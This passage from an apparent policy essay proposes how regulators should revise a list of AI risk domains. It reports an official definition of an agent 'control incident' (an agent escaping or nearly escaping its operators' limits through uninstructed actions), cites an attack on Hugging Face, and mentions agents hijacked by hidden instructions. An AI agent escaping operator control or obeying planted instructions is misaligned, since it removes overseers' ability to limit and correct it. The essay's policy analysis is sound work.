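- an agent escapes its operators' control, or nearly does.

The last event now has an official definition. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance that, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, defines a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. A near-miss is an event that falls short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The attack on Hugging Face would probably count as an incident. The agencies treat an agent's actions as instructed even when it is obeying a hacker's hidden instructions, so hijackings of that kind would not count. Officials should therefore also revise the list after a serious hijacking.

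These events should start a review of the list without changing it automatically. Officials could have 30 days to apply the tests for inclusion and publish their decision, which would give the initial alarm time to subside.

If Congress wrote the domains into a statute, they would be hard to revise. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, but Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Adding or dropping a domain could take years. The law could instead set the tests for inclusion and leave the list to the agencies, which would have to announce and explain every change. Each announcement should also name the domains that officials considered removing and explain why they kept them.
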